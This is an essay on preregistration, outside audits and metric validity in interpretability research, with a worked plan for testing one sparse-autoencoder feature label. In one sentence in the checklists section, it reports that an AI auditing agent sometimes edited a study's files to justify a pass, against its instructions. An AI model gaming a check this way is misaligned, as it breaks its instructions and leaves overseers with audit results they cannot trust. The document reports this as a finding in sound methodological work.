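Other researchers keep their own records of their predictions. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, saved its predictions in a file with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper acknowledges that these are local records, not entries in an outside registry. A hash can't show whether someone also wrote other files with different predictions and deleted them.

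Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers who use language models to classify data register their experiments for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researchers would refine their procedure on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

To test the idea, they asked models which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, so they counted any result of 53% or more as a false effect. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. The result reached 53% in 44 runs, but the same combination reached it again on the next model in only 12 of those cases (27%).

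For comparison, about 24% of all valid runs on this task reached 53%. A combination that had worked on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, so selecting it would have gained the researcher almost nothing.

Interpretability researchers could do the same with general claims, as long as the next model has open weights. Someone who thinks all language models contain a certain kind of attention head could register what she expects to find in the next one. But a claim about one feature of one model has to be tested on new text instead, because the next model doesn't contain that feature.

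### Predictions about models not yet trained

With small models, a researcher can register a prediction before training the model. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, did this to study a rule that a language model learns and then loses. After "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". A model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on web text, scored 94% on such sentences by step 925 but close to zero by step 3,500, although its training data still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar thought a simpler habit of predicting "he", which is more common overall, had displaced the rule.

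They predicted that they could destroy the rule in models that normally keep it by changing the pronoun after girls' names in the training text. When they changed every such pronoun, the rule disappeared in all three training runs, as predicted. When they changed 44% of them, the rule remained in all three runs.

The rule also disappeared in all three runs when they changed about 65%. But in two of those runs the edited text damaged unrelated abilities, so their registered rules didn't let them count this as a success. They also reported failed predictions. One assumed that every model trained on web text would end below 50%, but one model ended at 77%. Another, about publicly available models, missed its threshold by 0.008.

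This study is a good example of how to register and score predictions, but it is less informative about case studies of circuits because the registered predictions concerned the models' outputs, including the relative probabilities of "she" and "he". The analysis of individual attention heads was exploratory.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, requires registered predictions about mechanisms. The example is an Elman network, an early design that reads its input one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The proposed mechanism involves dimensions of that state that don't vary with the input. Bugaud's procedure, Predict-Intervene-Validate, has three stages:

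1. Predict: the researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers the measure she will use and tests it blind on new models. On 300 new networks, Bugaud's measure had an AUROC of 0.97. This means that if one picks a network with the predicted outcome and one without it at random, the measure ranks them correctly 97% of the time. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of its positive predictions were right, and it found 92.0% of the positive cases.
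2. Intervene: she edits weights or holds activations fixed, varies the size of the change and compares the results with controls. All 393 of Bugaud's tests on the proposed mechanism produced the expected break.
3. Validate: she checks whether the claim holds outside the original setting, without retuning anything. It held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Readers need this number to judge the two that passed, because with 15 attempts a narrow pass could easily be luck. Luck is a poor explanation, however, for an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 networks.

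Few case studies could follow this procedure in full. Researchers can train hundreds of small Elman networks, but not 300 copies of a commercial language model. Bugaud also proposes the procedure for claims about populations of models, and most case studies describe only one model.

Predictions in a 2026 forum post were less successful. The author trained small transformers on seven kinds of data, including Othello games and Bach's music, and published predictions for two of the seven before training. The hypothesis was that a model represents a property of its input if and only if it needs that property to predict the next token.

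The first test used paths through mazes. The next step in a path depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the path began. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 10 percentage points more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one. The difference was 15 points, with 20% accuracy on the trained model and 5% on the untrained one.

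The author then weakened the hypothesis. In the weaker version, models still mainly represent what they need, but attention also copies early tokens forward whether or not they are useful. The author registered a new test of this version on logs of requests to a web server, which made the change more than a convenient excuse. The author predicted that a probe would be able to recover the size category of the first request, which the model can simply copy, but not a running count of large responses, which the model would have to compute for no benefit.

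The prediction about the first request came true, with a gap of 17 points. The prediction about the count failed badly, with a gap of 29 points, or 22 after the author adjusted for the count's tendency to rise with position in the log. The author dropped the broader hypothesis and kept only the claim about copying, giving it roughly a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

The predictions were public, so the author couldn't claim afterward to have expected these results. But registration didn't make the web-server logs a good test. The models predicted shuffled logs about as well as real ones, so they may have learned little about the order of requests.

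### Checks by other people

A researcher who registers a prediction still runs and describes the test herself. Lan and colleagues want other people to audit published claims against shared guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers should guard against cherry-picking by evaluating on random samples or all the data and reporting cases where the explanation fails. They should also try their method on null baselines, such as scrambled labels, and confirm that its results get worse.

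Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for replications, failed experiments and corrections too small to publish as papers. It would also trace which results each claim depends on, so that readers could see which other claims are in doubt when a result is overturned. Getting people to do this work is difficult because checking a colleague's figures earns much less credit than a new paper. The platform would show each person's contributions, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no active users yet.

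Part of the checking could be automated. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a study's report, reruns its code and tests whether the findings hold on new data or models. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research and had human experts apply the same checklists. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and another 51 they missed.

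Someone reading only the report could not detect some of these problems. One study used only the first 20 examples to measure how well a circuit matched the model, without saying so. The correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full dataset, but the report had still misdescribed what the researcher did. Another paper reported experiments that were missing from its public code.

More than 90% of the 30 studies had at least one reproducibility failure. This figure is weak evidence about published case studies, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30. The checks also counted faults as minor as redundant code, and a study passed a check only if it passed in all three of the agent's runs. Three of the paper's authors were the human experts, with one expert per study.

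Working code doesn't guarantee that a conclusion follows from the results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions that connect results to conclusions. For example, someone who patches a direction and sees the output change may conclude that the network normally uses that direction. This follows only if the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway. In the three-neuron example from Makelov and colleagues, the patch did activate one.

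Lin and Liu chose ten well-known papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind a causal claim, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so to some extent. Lin and Liu want papers to say whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would change if an assumption were false.

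The recommendation is sensible, but the audit is weak. Only one person rated the ten papers. An extension to 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its two raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. The audit also marks Wang and colleagues' IOI study "no" for falsifiability tests, even though that team searched for sets of heads that would show its circuit was incomplete and reported finding some.

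Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a simpler way to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. Take a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- Association: if a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, information about refusal is present there. It doesn't follow that the layer produces the refusals.
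- Intervention: if changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. They might not be the only mechanism, or work the same way on a new kind of prompt.
- Counterfactual: this concerns what would have happened in one particular case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a request that it in fact obeyed.

By this standard, even a label that predicts exactly when a feature fires is only associational evidence. If ablating a circuit damages performance, that shows the circuit matters, but not that it is the only possible explanation of the behaviour.

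Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about simple edits. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Their point is stronger for a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful", because to test it the researcher would first have to know which activations represent that recognition.

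### Exploration, checklists and bad metrics

Olah and Jermyn's defence of qualitative research suggests an objection to preregistration. Researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for have nothing to register, and a field that required registration for everything would discover less. But a study can include both registered and exploratory work if it labels each. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical and experimental paper on how different networks represent the same things, lists the outcome of every registered prediction. It calls an analysis exploratory if nobody fixed a decision rule in advance, and post hoc if the researchers formulated the claim after seeing the result. Exploration would suffer only if reviewers treated the label as a sign of inferior work.

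Checklists can also create false confidence. Lan and colleagues warn about this and want guidelines to set minimum requirements, not certify that a study is correct. Lin and Liu concede that sections on assumptions could become a formality. Researchers could paste "we assume that the circuit is complete" into every paper without testing it. Bai and colleagues found that yes-or-no checks work badly when the evidence is mixed. In early runs, their agent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, against its instructions.

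The most serious objection is that a registered test proves little if its metric is bad. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads a feature's label and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, usually cropped the passages so that the feature's strongest activation fell on the middle token.

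Chen tested a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. On 500 random features of GPT-2 Small, the rule scored 97.9% balanced accuracy, while the language models that read the labels scored 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the few cases that could reveal whether the language models used this shortcut gave no sign that they did. But passing a preregistered threshold of 80% wouldn't show that a label was useful, because a rule that never reads the label would pass too.

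Chen recommends reporting the best score such a rule can achieve alongside the real score. When Chen instead cut ordinary text at random points, one model's predicted activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331. Shuffling the labels among features lowered the correlation to 0.013, so the model was using the labels on these passages.

### Which charge each fix answers

Registering a prediction is the most direct answer to the just-so story charge, because the researcher has to say in advance what would count against her explanation. Stating her causal assumptions also helps, since it makes clear what else has to be true for her explanation to hold. Neither step answers the cherry-picking charge. For that, she would need to study a random sample of features, or at least report how many she examined and what share of the model they cover.

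Answering the stamp-collecting charge requires predictions about models that the researcher hasn't studied. Rerunning the code doesn't directly answer any of the three charges, because a just-so story can be based on correct code. But the other checks depend on rerunning the code, since a prediction that came true because of a bug isn't evidence for the explanation.

### A registered test for one feature

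Suppose a researcher has examined 400 sparse autoencoder features in an open-weight model. She thinks that one of them fires on legal text and not on formal language in general. She posts this plan on a public registry, says how many features she examined and promises to publish the result:

1. The feature counts as firing on a passage if any token reaches 20% of the highest activation she has recorded before registering.
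2. All the test passages will come from text published during the following month, cut into 100-word pieces at random points.
3. Without running the model, a colleague will collect 200 legal passages and 200 formal passages on other subjects. Fifty of the legal passages will be informal, such as forum posts from tenants facing eviction.
4. The colleague will then run the model on a large random sample of the month's text and draw 200 passages at random from those on which the feature fires. Two people who can't see the activations will decide which of these are legal, and a third will settle disagreements.
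5. The feature should fire on at least 170 of the 200 legal passages and at most 20 of the 200 other formal ones. At least 170 of the 200 firings should be on legal text. Missing any of these thresholds refutes the label.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, used a similar contract. The researchers recorded six predictions for each model, each with a numerical threshold, before computing any result on the held-out data.

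The threshold of 170 separates good labels from mediocre ones fairly well. If the feature fires on 90% of legal passages in general, it has about a 99% chance of reaching 170 out of 200. If it fires on 80%, the chance is less than 5%. A feature that doesn't fire on informal legal writing can't reach 170, because only 150 of the legal passages are formal. A feature that fires on any formal language will fire on far more than 20 of the formal passages that aren't legal.

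The researcher can't have tuned her label to the test passages, because nobody had published them when she registered. The random cuts remove the clue that Chen found in the position of the strongest activation. For a null baseline, her colleague could apply the same thresholds to 100 other features chosen at random from the same autoencoder. If several passed as "legal text" features, the thresholds would be too easy to meet.

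Suppose the feature fires on 185 of the legal passages and 12 of the other formal ones, but only 140 of the 200 firings are on legal text. She has to withdraw the label, even though it met two of the three thresholds. If most of the 60 exceptions are rules for board games, she can propose "legal text and game rules", but she will need another month's text to test it.

If the original label had passed and she wanted to claim that the model uses the feature, she would have to register an ablation and predict how much more the model's performance will drop on legal text than on other text. To make a claim about models in general, she could predict that an autoencoder trained the same way on the next model in the family will contain a feature that meets the same three thresholds. She should also fix in advance how many candidates her colleague may test, since a search through a million features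 might find one that passes by luck.
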